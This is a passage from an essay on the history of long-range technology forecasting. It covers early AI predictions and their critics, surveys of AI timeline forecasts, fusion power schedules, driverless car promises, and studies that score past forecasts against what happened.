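The early researchers also misjudged which tasks were hard. According to a history that Muehlhauser quotes, many believed that whoever understood great chess playing would understand the core of human intellect. Chess seems hard because most people are bad at it. Michie pointed out that no human is an amateur at finding their way around or handling objects, because everyone has practised for most of their waking life and has forgotten learning how. A fixed program with simple equations could steer a spacecraft to the Moon and back, but nobody could write one to go to the tobacconist's and back, because the stairs might be blocked or the front door locked. Simon had partly anticipated this when he wrote that people would keep their advantage in rough surroundings. He was roughly right about the order in which machines would master different kinds of work, but his dates were far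 too early.

The founders also had almost no computing power by later standards. At a panel discussion in 1961, Minsky said he doubted that an IBM 704 with more memory could be as intelligent as a person in fairly broad areas, but he still thought it was possible. A 2015 smartphone was about 2.9 million times as fast as the IBM 704.

### The critics, and their own mistakes

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus wrote the best-known attack on early AI, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, for the RAND Corporation in 1965. He argued that people solve problems by noticing what matters in a situation and ignoring the rest, not by checking possibilities one at a time or applying explicit rules. Programs built on rules and search had no equivalent ability, he argued, so their early successes on simple problems gave no reason to expect success on hard ones.

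Some histories portray Dreyfus as an ill-informed outsider whom AI researchers were right to ignore. Muehlhauser expected to agree, but after reading Dreyfus's report he judged its criticisms "largely correct, for roughly the right reasons", and found that the researchers who answered it had often misrepresented it.

Dreyfus's claims were too broad. In his report, he often called something impossible for a "digital computer" when his argument applied only to the programming methods of the 1960s. Today's neural networks, which learn from examples instead of following written rules, also run on digital computers. Rutherford's "moonshine" remark about atomic power was too broad in the same way. Dreyfus also wrote that no chess program could play even at amateur level. According to RealClearBooks, this was true in 1965, but two years later a program called Mac Hack beat him.

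James Lighthill, an applied mathematician, reviewed the field for Britain's Science Research Council in 1973. He concluded that AI had fallen far short of its promises and blamed much of this on the combinatorial explosion. Michie, who worked on AI at Edinburgh, agreed about the obstacle but thought programs could get around it with stored knowledge. The government sided with Lighthill and ended its support for AI research at all but two universities.

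Lighthill was mostly right about the state of the field in 1973. But he was wrong to see little future for research on general-purpose machines, as opposed to specialised automation and the study of the brain, though this error took decades to become obvious. The government restored the funding in the 1980s, when companies had begun to profit from expert systems, programs that apply a specialist's rules to a narrow task. One such program was saving the computer maker DEC an estimated $40 million a year by 1986.

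Other critics did worse. In 1961, the librarian Mortimer Taube argued that Kurt Gödel's theorem about the limits of formal systems ruled out machine intelligence, but he didn't explain why it wouldn't also rule out intelligent brains. In 1969 Minsky, despite his optimism about AI, published a book with Seymour Papert that proved limits on what simple neural networks could do. According to a standard textbook, funding for such networks then dwindled to almost nothing. Nearly all of today's leading AI systems descend from them.

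Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, probably had the best judgement of anyone at the time. In 1961 he suggested that tasks such as recognising patterns and translating languages might need a new kind of machine, in which no single component has a simple function and groups of components work together. That is a fair description of a neural network. In 1963 he added that he did not expect spectacular results from this approach within a decade or two. He thought machines smarter than people were a long way off, if they ever came.

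### How typical the famous predictions were

Most early AI papers contain no forecast, according to Muehlhauser. Researchers who expected slow progress may have had less reason to write about it, so the published predictions probably overstate the optimism of the time. Not all reporters were credulous. Burck (1964), in *Will the Computer Outwit Man*, told readers of *Fortune* about the "colossal job" that remained. A chess expert quoted in the Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon* recalls laughing at Simon's prediction that a computer would become chess champion, because he "knew too much about chess".

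At the 1961 panel, John Pierce of Bell Labs said he was no expert on computers, but he doubted that they would soon do much that resembled thinking. McCarthy told him that his general picture was almost completely false, and Pierce replied that he was "not at all converted". When Minsky offered to bet that a computer could eventually read handwriting faster than a person, Pierce asked how long he would have to wait.

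The best evidence of ordinary opinion is a poll of 67 British and American computer scientists that Michie reported. In 1972 they estimated how long it would take to build a computer with adult human intelligence:

- 27% said 20 years or less
- 32% said between 20 and 50 years
- 42% said more than 50 years

The respondents were therefore much less optimistic than Simon or Minsky, although a majority still expected human-level AI by 2022, which was too early. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* compares the poll with ten surveys made since 2005 and puts the poll's median at 50 years, the third longest of the eleven. That figure is rough, because the poll seems to have offered no answers between 20 and 50 years. The poll came after several disappointments, so it cannot show what the same people would have said in 1958.

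Muehlhauser also asked whether a careful outsider could have known better at the time. He guesses that after fewer than 15 hours of study, mostly spent talking to optimists such as Simon and Minsky, he might well have believed them. After more than 40 hours, he would probably have sided with Shannon and Pierce. He admits that he can't remove the effect of hindsight from this guess. An outsider in 1961 would also have had to work out that Shannon's doubts deserved more weight than Taube's.

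The people closest to early AI research were too optimistic, which complicates the lesson from flight and fission, where insiders were too pessimistic. A chess player and a self-described non-expert judged AI better. In all three cases someone slightly removed from the work judged well, but nobody could have known in advance whether the insiders would be too optimistic or too pessimistic.

### The cluster of predictions about twenty years ahead

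People often joke that human-level AI is always twenty years away. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) tested this on 257 predictions made since 1950, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year, for example by taking the midpoint of a range.

Armstrong and Sotala had expected the forecasts to be poor, because people become good judges when they get quick feedback on their errors, and forecasters of human-level AI get none. Armstrong and Sotala also distinguished "grind", such as the engineering for the Moon landing, from insight, such as the discovery of fission. They used the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture in mathematics, as another example of a problem that needs insight. Mathematicians seldom try to predict when someone will settle such a problem, and Armstrong and Sotala wrote that any predicted date would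 need much larger error bars than a forecast of grind.

Experts' dates often differed by fifty years. But 34 of the 95 predictions (36%) were for AI to arrive in 16 to 25 years. One popular explanation is that such a date is close enough to make a researcher's work seem important, but distant enough that nobody will hold the researcher to it. Another is that forecasters expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from dying. The data did not support the second explanation, since only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

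Armstrong and Sotala's most quoted result was that experts and non-experts made nearly identical predictions. It was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that their public data did not record who was an expert. They had apparently misread a column that recorded whether a prediction rested on expert authority or on something else, such as a model. An expert who gave reasons could therefore count as a non-expert. Good, the futurist Ray Kurzweil and three others appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong recalculated the results with proper categories:

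| Group | Predicted AI in 10 to 25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The groups differ a lot. The cluster also looks weaker, because the same 36% now covers 15 years instead of 10. The cluster is strongest among people who had chosen to work on AGI, presumably in part because they thought it was achievable soon.

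AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes further corrections to the data. AI Impacts removed duplicates, repeated predictions by the same person within ten years, survey results that had been counted as single predictions, and entries that weren't about general AI. It also added some missing predictions, which left 65. The median predicted year stayed at 2030, and the mean moved from 2040 to 2046. AI Impacts then compared these public statements with surveys of similar people, and about half of the surveys gave later dates, often by around a decade. One would expect this if people with exciting forecasts are more likely to publish them.

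Even the corrected collection is a narrow sample. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of it came from early AI scientists, one close-knit group of futurists from the 1990s, and one series of interviews in 2011 and 2012.

Armstrong and Sotala also found that the 15 predictions that had already failed looked much like the rest, and suggested that newer forecasts might suffer from the same errors. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because a prediction could have failed by 2012 only if its date had passed. The failures therefore could not include any very long forecasts, whether or not those were better.

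The corrected data suggest that the pioneers were unusually optimistic. All six predictions from before 1980 put AI less than 30 years ahead, which is the median for the whole collection. If each independently had an even chance of falling below the median, the probability that all six would do so is 0.5⁶, or about 1.6%. The true probability is higher, because several of the forecasters knew one another and had seen the same few programs succeed.

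## Fusion power and driverless cars, whose deadlines kept moving

Like the AI pioneers of the 1950s, physicists working on fusion power predicted major advances within twenty years. In the 2010s, car makers and technology companies promised driverless cars within about five years. Both groups kept missing their deadlines, but for different reasons. Fusion researchers faced unsolved physics and rarely got the money their schedules assumed. The car companies had plenty of money and working prototypes, but turning a prototype into a taxi service was much harder than they had expected.

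### Bhabha's two decades

Fusion releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei, usually forms of hydrogen. In August 1955 the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha opened a United Nations conference in Geneva by predicting that someone would find a way to control fusion "within the next two decades", as quoted by the Indian think tank Gateway House. According to Time's *The Atomic Future* (1955), some scientists present found this highly optimistic, and Bhabha answered that he was being conservative. Lewis Strauss, head of the US Atomic Energy Commission, would say only that fusion power was a long-range project.

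Bhabha's date was more reasonable than it looks. Fission took nine years to go from the first bomb in 1945 to a small Soviet power station in 1954. The first hydrogen bomb test was in 1952, so the same gap would have put fusion power in 1961, and Bhabha allowed more than twice as long. But a fission reactor works at ordinary temperatures, while fusion fuel has to reach tens of millions of degrees and stay together long enough to burn. Physicists found this hot gas, called plasma, much harder to contain than they had hoped, as *Historical Perspective on the United States Fusion Program* (Dean, 2004) recounts.

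According to a story in the trade magazine Modern Power Systems, a journalist at the next conference, in 1958, asked Bhabha how long fusion would now take, and he replied "Twenty minus two". If the story is true, his predicted date had slipped by only one year in three years.

### The 1976 plan and its five dates

In July 1976, the U.S. Energy Research and Development Administration published a much more careful schedule, the *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan*. It covers reactors that hold the plasma with magnets, chiefly the tokamak, a doughnut-shaped Soviet design. Because Congress would decide the budget, the planners gave a separate date for a demonstration power station at each of five funding levels, which they called Logics.

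| Logic | Funding | Demonstration plant | Total cost (1978 dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Research at an arbitrary level | Possibly never | Not given |
| II | Moderate growth, with projects waiting for money | Early 21st century | $16.2 billion |
| III (reference case) | Aggressive | 1998 | $15.5 billion |
| IV | Accelerated | Early to mid-1990s | $14.8 billion |
| V | Everything the researchers could use | About 1990 | $20.1 billion |

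Going slower would not have saved money, because the government would have had to pay the scientists and run the laboratories every year until the plant opened. The dates also depended on experimental results. With Logic III funding, the planners expected a tokamak plant in 1995 if the results were good and in 2005 if they were disappointing.

Congress turned the plan into a law calling for a 20-year, $20 billion effort, and President Carter signed it in October 1980. The energy crisis was ending, and the government never carried the law out. In 1978 dollars, the reference case required more than $700 million a year around 1990, but the actual 1990 budget was roughly $160 million ($318 million before adjusting for inflation). A government panel then proposed 2025 as the new target, assuming the budget would almost double by 1996. Congress instead cut it by a third that year. Dean, who had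 chaired the group that wrote the 1976 plan, notes that the programme that followed had no target date.

People often count 1998 among fusion's failed predictions, but it was a conditional forecast whose condition was never met. To turn it into a prediction of what would happen, someone had to estimate the funding too. Suppose the planners gave the plant a 60% chance by 1998 with Logic III money and 5% without it, and an observer of Congress gave the money a 15% chance. The unconditional forecast is then

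0.15 × 0.60 + 0.85 × 0.05 ≈ 13%.

(The figures are invented.) Even if the planners were right about the physics, a reader who remembered only "1998" would have been badly misled.

A lack of money doesn't explain every delay, though. The plan's next big machine, the Tokamak Fusion Test Reactor, got its funding, but it was due in mid-1981 and didn't make its first plasma until December 1982. Two much larger projects also got most of the money they needed, and both were years late.

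### ITER's receding start

ITER is an experimental tokamak that Europe and six other partners are building in southern France. It is designed to produce 500 megawatts of fusion heat from 50 megawatts of heating, for 400 seconds at a time, but not to generate electricity. First plasma, the machine's first test with hot gas inside, was originally scheduled for 2016. Fusion Power Associates' *ITER Council Adopts New Schedule* (2009) and World Nuclear News' *New schedule agreed for Iter fusion project* record the early revisions. The ITER Organization's *ITER Council endorses updated project schedule to Deuterium-Tritium Operation* (2016) and *Press Conference Summary* (2024) record the later ones.

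| Schedule of | First operation | Deuterium-tritium fuel | Years until that fuel |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2009 | Late 2018 | 2026 | 17 |
| July 2010 | November 2019 | March 2027 | 17 |
| November 2016 | 2025 | 2035 | 19 |
| July 2024 | 2034 | 2039 | 15 |

The machine needs deuterium and tritium, two forms of hydrogen, for its main experiments. In the fifteen years between the first and last rows, the planned date for using them moved thirteen years later.

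The 2024 revision of ITER's schedule shows how a change of milestone can make a delay look longer than it is. Physics World's *ITER fusion reactor hit by massive decade-long delay and €5bn price hike* compares first operation in 2034 with 2025, but the 2025 event would have been a brief test of an unfinished machine. The new plan starts with a much more complete machine and delays the main experiments by four years. The organisation's explanations included the pandemic, components that were harder to make than expected, faulty parts and planning that was "too optimistic".

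ITER has done better since. On 28 July 2026, its engineers lowered the sixth of nine core sections into place, almost six months ahead of the revised schedule, according to ITER Organization's *Two-thirds of ITER tokamak core now in place* (2026). As of October, the 2034 and 2039 dates had not changed.

### The laser that ignited ten years late

The National Ignition Facility (NIF) in California uses a different method. Its 192 laser beams heat the inside of a small cylinder, and the resulting X-rays crush a capsule of hydrogen fuel. Ignition means that the fuel gives off more energy than the laser delivers. Supporters had all but guaranteed ignition when NIF opened in 2009, relying on computer simulations, but the official campaign ended in September 2012 without achieving it. According to Physics Today's *NIF ignition milestone remains elusive with 10 months to go*, the best shots produced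 only 20% of the energy that the simulations predicted, even after researchers had adjusted the simulations.

Some people then became too pessimistic. In May 2016 the agency that funds NIF wrote that the question was whether the machine could reach ignition in its current configuration, not when. Stephen Bodner, a laser physicist who had predicted in 1995 that instabilities would prevent ignition, told Physics Today that this confirmed his view (*NIF may never ignite, DOE admits*, 2016). On 5 December 2022 NIF reached ignition, producing 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy from 2.05 megajoules of laser light. Bodner's confidence was unjustified, but the agency's doubt was defensible because it concerned the 2016 configuration, and the team had since raised the laser's energy and improved the targets.

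AIP's *National Ignition Facility Achieves Long-Sought Fusion Goal* (2022) explains why this was not a power source. The lasers draw about 300 megajoules of electricity for each shot, so the fusion energy was about 1% of what the facility used. A plant must also turn heat back into electricity. If *G* is the energy gain of the target, *η* the efficiency of the laser and *c* the efficiency of the generator, the plant breaks even when

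*G* × *η* × *c* = 1.

NIF's laser is about 0.7% efficient. With a 40% efficient generator, the target would need a gain of roughly 370 to break even. Its gain was 1.5 in 2022, and the record by early 2026 was about 4, from a yield of 8.6 megajoules. A laser with 10% efficiency would reduce the required gain to 25. NIF also fires about once a day at most, while a plant would need to fire 5 to 20 times a second, as OKDiario's *California fires the world's largest energy laser at a target* reports from the laboratory's figures.

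The result showed that laser ignition was possible, but most of the engineering remained to be done. Kim Budil, the laboratory's director, made another conditional forecast in 2022, saying that with concerted investment, "a few decades" of research might make a plant possible. Investors have since supplied some of the money, including $450 million for Inertia Enterprises (2026), which wants to build on NIF's method. But no fusion plant supplies electricity to a grid, 51 years after the date Bhabha forecast.

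### Promises of driverless cars, 2012 to 2020

Early forecasts about driverless cars were too pessimistic. In 2004 the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane used a left turn across oncoming traffic as an example of a task that would be very hard for computers to learn. That March, the US defence research agency DARPA held a 142-mile desert race for driverless vehicles, and none got further than about seven miles. Five vehicles finished a similar race in October 2005. By 2010 Google's cars were driving themselves around California with a human ready to take over.

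After such rapid progress, five more years must have seemed plenty.

| Who and when | Promise | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Sergey Brin, Google, September 2012 | Ordinary people will use self-driving cars within five years | Selected riders, with a safety driver, in 2017; open to the public in Phoenix without one in October 2020 |
| Nissan, August 2013 | Affordable self-driving cars on sale by 2020 | Only driver assistance by 2020 |
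| Elon Musk, Tesla, December 2015 | Complete autonomy in about two years | Not achieved by 2017 |
| Mark Fields, Ford, August 2016 | Cars without steering wheels in large-scale ride-hailing by 2021 | Never launched; Ford's partner Argo AI closed in 2022 |
| John Zimmer, Lyft, September 2016 | Most Lyft rides in autonomous cars within five years | Lyft sold its self-driving unit in 2021 |
| General Motors, November 2017 | Large-scale robotaxi service in big cities in 2019 | Its company Cruise began charging for driverless rides in 2022; GM stopped funding it in 2024 |
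| Waymo, formerly Google's project, March 2018 | Up to 20,000 Jaguars within a few years, enough for a million trips a day | About half a million rides a week in November 2026 |
| Elon Musk, Tesla, April 2019 | More than a million robotaxis in 2020 | A small service in Austin in June 2025, with an employee in each car |

Brin's forecast came true about three years late, a modest error. Waymo's target was far more demanding, and by late 2026 the company had reached about a fourteenth of it.

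The well-known missed deadlines make the driverless-car field look worse than it was, because some of its leaders made cautious statements that have held up well. In January 2017 Gill Pratt, the head of Toyota's research institute, said that nobody in the industry was close to a car that could drive itself everywhere. Chris Urmson, who led Google's project, suggested in 2016 that the wait might be three years or thirty, because the cars would come first to places with good weather and easy roads.

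### Why a good demonstration was not a service

In October 2015 Steve Mahan, who is blind, rode alone through Austin in a Google car with no steering wheel or pedals. The public could not ride in a driverless taxi until five years later, and then only in part of one metropolitan area.

A demonstration needs far less reliability than a service. Suppose a car makes a serious mistake once every 1,000 miles on average. It will complete a ten-mile demonstration without one about 99% of the time. A fleet of such cars giving half a million five-mile rides a week will make 2,500 serious mistakes in that week. Most of them will happen in situations that are individually rare, such as a flooded street or a police officer waving traffic through a red light, and engineers can't list all such situations in advance.

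Proving safety also takes a long time. Driving in America causes about 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated how far driverless cars would have to go without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they were no worse than human drivers. If the death rate per mile is *p*, the chance of *n* miles without a death is about (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives *n* ≈ 3 ÷ *p*, or about 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need more than twelve years. One death would lengthen the test, and a major change to the software might mean starting again.

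Regulators can slow a launch or end one. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. But some delays continued after regulators gave permission. California's utilities commission approved Waymo's freeway service in March 2024 (The San Francisco Standard, *Waymo, newly unleashed on freeways, causes chaos on 101 ramp*, 2024), and Waymo first offered it to the public in California in November 2025. Cost also mattered, since each new car needs expensive sensors and each new city needs maps, depots and staff who can help a stuck vehicle.

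### Waymo in late 2026

By November 2026 Waymo was giving more than half a million rides a week, *Fortune* reported that month. The company analyzed more than 270 million driverless miles and found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had. For crashes with serious injuries or worse, Waymo's figure is 95% fewer, according to Scripps News' *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*. Injuries are much more common than deaths, so a firm comparison is possible sooner. The fleet had only just covered the minimum distance that Kalra and Paddock calculated for deaths.

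On 5 November three Waymo cars drove into a closed construction zone on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from all the state's freeways on 11 November. Waymo then paused freeway rides in its other markets, while city rides continued.

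The company had already paused freeway rides in May for similar reasons, recalled about 3,900 vehicles in June and resumed the rides in July, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (2026) and Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026). The problem dated back at least to the San Francisco incident in April 2024, which began when a Waymo stopped behind traffic cones and five more followed it into the closed road.

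A driverless car can therefore be much safer than a person on average and still mishandle something that most people find obvious. Whether driverless cars have arrived depends on the milestone. Ordinary people can now use one, which was Brin's milestone, but no car can drive itself everywhere a human driver can go.

### Sincere dates and dates that raise money

Musk announced the million robotaxis at a presentation for investors on 22 April 2019. Ten days later Tesla began a sale of shares and bonds that raised more than $2 billion. In 2016 Tesla had released a video of a car apparently driving itself. Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of Autopilot software, testified in 2022 that the team had mapped the route beforehand and that a test car had hit a fence during the filming period.

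This makes the dates less credible, but it doesn't prove that Musk disbelieved them. GM spent more than $10 billion on Cruise, which is hard to explain if its managers thought their own forecast was only publicity. Optimists are also more likely to found such companies and win funding, so public dates can be biased even when the people who give them are sincere.

A predicted date is not evidence of when a technology will arrive if the speaker would have given the same date regardless of progress, whether or not the speaker believes it. This applies to experts who say "decades away", and also to companies that need investors. It is often hard to tell whether such a company would have named the same date anyway, and the same is true of AI executives' predictions.

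Public agencies have similar incentives, which can reverse after a failure. Stephen Dean told Physics Today in 2016 that officials, having missed the deadline, no longer wanted "to be held to ignition". Their new goal for 2020 was only to determine whether NIF could ignite. People who have just missed an ambitious deadline have good reason to set the next one cautiously, which may partly explain why ITER's assembly is now ahead of schedule.

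### What carries over to AI delivered as software

A fusion company must build every plant, and Waymo must equip every car. An AI company can offer a new model to millions of people on release day if it has enough computer chips to run the model. The gap between first success and wide use should therefore usually be shorter for AI software than for cars.

The delay between an impressive demonstration and practical use depends on how easily users can catch mistakes. Suppose an AI finds a correct proof in only 1% of its attempts, but a computer can check each one. After 300 independent attempts, the chance of at least one correct proof is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. A driverless car can't rely on repeated attempts, because it has to make each left turn safely the first time. Much office work lies in between. If a task takes 100 steps and an AI gets each one right 99% of the time but doesn't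 notice its errors, it completes the whole task correctly only 37% of the time. For such work, a demonstration may again come years before a company can stop checking the results.

Copying software also copies its faults. Human drivers make different mistakes from one another, but Waymo's cars all run much the same software, so a single weakness led to the recall of thousands of them. The company can send a repair to every car just as easily, though the return to the freeways in July 2026 shows that a repair may not be enough.

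The comparison with driverless cars is weakest for the automated coder, an AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human programmers. The company can use the system internally before it has a product, a public licence or any customers, and its engineers can test the code before relying on it. The main causes of the delay in driverless cars are therefore mostly absent, so that delay is a poor reason to add ten years to the forecast date for the automated coder.

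## How long-range forecasts have scored, and what their record allows one to infer

People remember the forecasts about flight, fission, early AI, fusion and driverless cars partly because they went so wrong. A fairer test scores every forecast in a large collection. Several researchers have tried this for forecasts made ten to fifty years ahead. The share they judged correct ranges from under 10% to almost 90%, and much of the difference comes from the scoring rules.

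### Predicting what and predicting when

One of the best results comes from forecasts of military technology. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) evaluates 81 predictions about ground warfare in 2020, taken from a handful of 1990s works, one of them a novel. Ten senior US Army scientists scored the predictions from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true). A prediction counted as entirely true if anyone in any country had built and tested the system, put it on sale, or used it, even experimentally. The average score was 0.76.

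Five years earlier, Fye and colleagues had published a much lower figure. Of the technology forecasts they examined that looked eleven years or more ahead, only 14% succeeded, compared with 38% to 39% of the shorter ones. They counted a forecast as successful only if the event happened within 30% of the forecast's length on either side of the predicted year, so a forecast made in 1980 for the year 2000 succeeded only if the event came between 1994 and 2006. Kott and Perconti asked only whether the technology existed by 2020, and gave full credit even if it had arrived in 1999. The two collections also differ in other ways, so it is unclear how much of the gap the scoring rule explains. But an AI timeline is a forecast of a date, so the 14% is more relevant to it than Kott and Perconti's 0.76.

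Kott and Perconti also acknowledge that they didn't count technologies that appeared but that none of the forecasters had predicted. A forecaster who named ten obvious weapons and missed the most important one would get a perfect score. The average also isn't the score of any one forecaster a general could have followed, and some of the predictions contradict each other. One prediction is that an aircraft will carry an electromagnetic gun, and another is that no ground or air vehicle will.

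The predictions about sensing, communication and computing averaged 0.87, and those about weapons, armour and vehicles 0.65. Richard Albright had found a similar pattern in *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener. About 80% of its forecasts on computers and communications came true, but fewer than half of those in other fields did. Albright suggested that the first group did better because computers were already getting steadily cheaper and more capable in 1967, so a forecaster could extend the trend. Predictions of human-level AI from the same decade were also about computers but failed, perhaps because nobody had a comparable measure of how close a machine was to human intelligence.

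Across all fields, about 45% of the book's forecasts were accurate. In *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, Muehlhauser (2016) judged Kahn and Wiener grossly overconfident because he read them as 90% to 95% sure of each forecast.

### Three novelists and a professional futurist

The economist Tyler Cowen challenged people who rely on long-range forecasts about AI by asking, "How good were past thinkers at predicting the future?" He told them not to pick only thinkers who are famous for having been right. Holden Karnofsky responded in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* with a study he had commissioned from the research firm Arb Research. He chose Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein because they were famous for their science fiction, whether or not their serious predictions came true.

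Arb's researchers searched 475 files, about a third of the three men's non-fiction, for predictions that involved technology. They marked each one correct, incorrect or ambiguous, and rated how far it departed from what people expected at the time. These are the results for predictions at least 30 years ahead:

| Writer | Correct | Incorrect | Ambiguous | Share correct, without the ambiguous | Same share, difficult predictions only |
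|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 48% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 58% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 6% |

If the ambiguous predictions count as failures, the overall shares fall to 35%, 40% and 28%.

Asimov's 1964 predictions for 2014 give an idea of what the percentages mean. He correctly predicted that only uncrewed ships would have landed on Mars and that people would read documents on their telephone screens. He wrongly predicted that ground vehicles would increasingly travel a foot or two above the road.

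Karnofsky thinks this record is about what one would expect from a thoughtful person who makes a modest effort. He had already argued that AI could make this the most important century in history, so he had a stake in the answer, but he published all the predictions so that readers could disagree. A score of 45% would be poor for coin tosses but excellent for predicting telephone screens fifty years ahead, so it can't be interpreted without a measure of how hard the predictions were. Most of the predictions had no date, and Arb assigned each of these the average horizon of the writer's dated ones. The study is therefore better evidence about whether people can foresee technologies than about whether they can predict when those technologies will arrive.

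The scores also depend partly on the scorer's judgment. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer had a language model extract and score the predictions in one Asimov article under much the same rules as Arb's. The model gave the same score as Arb to 7 of the 10 predictions that Spicer could match between the two sets.

Scorers disagree widely about the record of the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil. His admirers often say that 86% of his predictions came true. According to Karnofsky, one assessment of Kurzweil's 1999 predictions about 2009 found about as many true as false, and another found 52% of his predictions about 2019 flatly false. The programmer Dan Luu, whose dissent Spicer mentions, checked a list that one admirer had cited to support the 86% figure and put its accuracy at 7%. Luu read predictions as written and gave little credit for coming close. None of the well-known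 futurists Luu could score got above 10%. Luu found better records among people with deep knowledge of one field, such as Microsoft's executives in the 1990s, but had picked these people from memory, knowing they had been right.

### Tetlock's experts, 25 years later

The psychologist Philip Tetlock avoided most of these problems by asking for probabilities on exact questions. For his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*, 284 experts gave about 82,000 probabilities for political and economic events, mostly one to five years ahead. Specialists struggled to beat experts from other fields, and often did no better than a simple extrapolation of past frequencies. Newspapers exaggerated this finding, reporting that experts do no better than chimpanzees throwing darts. Accuracy fell as the events became more distant.

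The book offers almost no evidence about the accuracy of longer forecasts, because by 2005 only a few of the ten-year forecasts and none of the 25-year ones had come due. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser, 2019) nevertheless quotes Tetlock as writing that there was no evidence that anyone could predict geopolitics or economics ten years out "beyond the excruciatingly obvious".

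Tetlock later found some. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, scored forecasts that 13 people had made in 1988 and 34 in 1997. The forecasters had judged which of about twenty candidates would openly become nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 they also judged 40 possible secessions and border changes. The table gives the Brier scores for the 25-year forecasts, where 0 is perfect:

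| Who or what made the forecast | Nuclear weapons | Borders |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists in the subject | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Other forecasters | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| A rule that always gives the true average frequency | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| A rule that always predicts no change | 0.12 | 0.23 |

The rule in the third row has an unfair advantage, since nobody could have known in 1988 how often change would occur, but the nuclear specialists still beat it. On average, they gave a 72% chance to the countries that acquired nuclear weapons within 25 years and 9% to those that didn't. The research team's reply to commentators, *Exploring the Limits on Meliorism*, calls this success the surprise of the study. Specialists on borders, however, did no better than anyone else.

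But the evidence is thin. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea changed their nuclear status, and only 15 of the forecasters were nuclear specialists. Tetlock and colleagues deliberately chose things that change slowly, and concede that they were "posing easy questions in a placid period of history". The specialists also had to judge which governments would build a weapon that engineers already understood, and that is probably easier than predicting when somebody will invent something.

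Another result bears more directly on AI: many forecasters did not raise their probabilities enough as the period grew longer. If the risk is constant, a 10% chance over five years implies a 41% chance (1 − 0.9⁵) over twenty-five, but most people who started at 10% or more gave a lower figure for the longer period than this formula does.

In 1997 the team also asked forecasters how likely it was that a nuclear weapon would be used in combat within 25 years. Nuclear specialists gave an average of 11%, and the other forecasters 18%. None was used, so the specialists scored better. But if one had been used before 2007, the specialists' Brier score would have been 0.85, worse than the others' 0.73. Sceptics who give transformative AI a low probability would likewise score worse than other forecasters if it arrived.

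### Why the evidence beyond ten years is thin

In 2019, before these results were out, Muehlhauser searched for good studies of forecasts ten or more years ahead and found hardly any. He had also commissioned a new one from Mullins, who had co-written Fye's study. Mullins collected and scored more long-range forecasts from old documents, but the results were hard to learn from for many of the same reasons.

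Vagueness was one reason some forecasts were hard to score. A 1980 forecast in Mullins's collection put the world's population in 2000 at 6.35 billion, which is easy to check against the actual figure of about 6.1 billion. But a 1964 forecast that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988 didn't specify how accurate a reliable forecast is. Another forecast was that a central data store "with wide access" would exist between 1971 and 1991. The early internet met that description if wide access means thousands of people, but the forecast was decades too early if it means billions.

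Few forecasters gave probabilities, so a reader can't tell whether someone who was right half the time was badly overconfident or perfectly calibrated. Most studies also lack a baseline, such as the guesses of ordinary educated people from the same year. A baseline can make a high score less impressive. Kott and Perconti describe a 1981 study in which forecasters judged whether each of 18 developments in mental health care would happen within thirty years. The forecasters were right about 13 of them, or 72%, but someone tossing a coin for each question would do at least as well about one time in twenty.

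Forecasters also had little reason to try hard, because hardly anyone planned to check their forecasts. Muehlhauser could find no sign that the people behind even the most famous long-range studies ever went back to score them. He concluded that the old exercises cannot settle whether long-range forecasting is possible, and that his own organisation should write down exact forecasts with probabilities so that someone could score them later.

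### "Such predictions have always failed"

Sceptics often argue that today's predictions of human-level AI will fail because all past ones have. The argument depends on several premises, some stronger than others.

An argument from the failure of past predictions can't count most of those in Armstrong and Sotala's collection, which hadn't come due by 2012. Those whose dates have passed did fail, but none of them could have succeeded before human-level AI arrived. On 16 December 1903, the day before the Wright brothers' first powered flight, everyone who had predicted powered flight by an earlier date had been wrong too. In every field, only failures come before the first success, so a run of failures alone can't show whether success is near.

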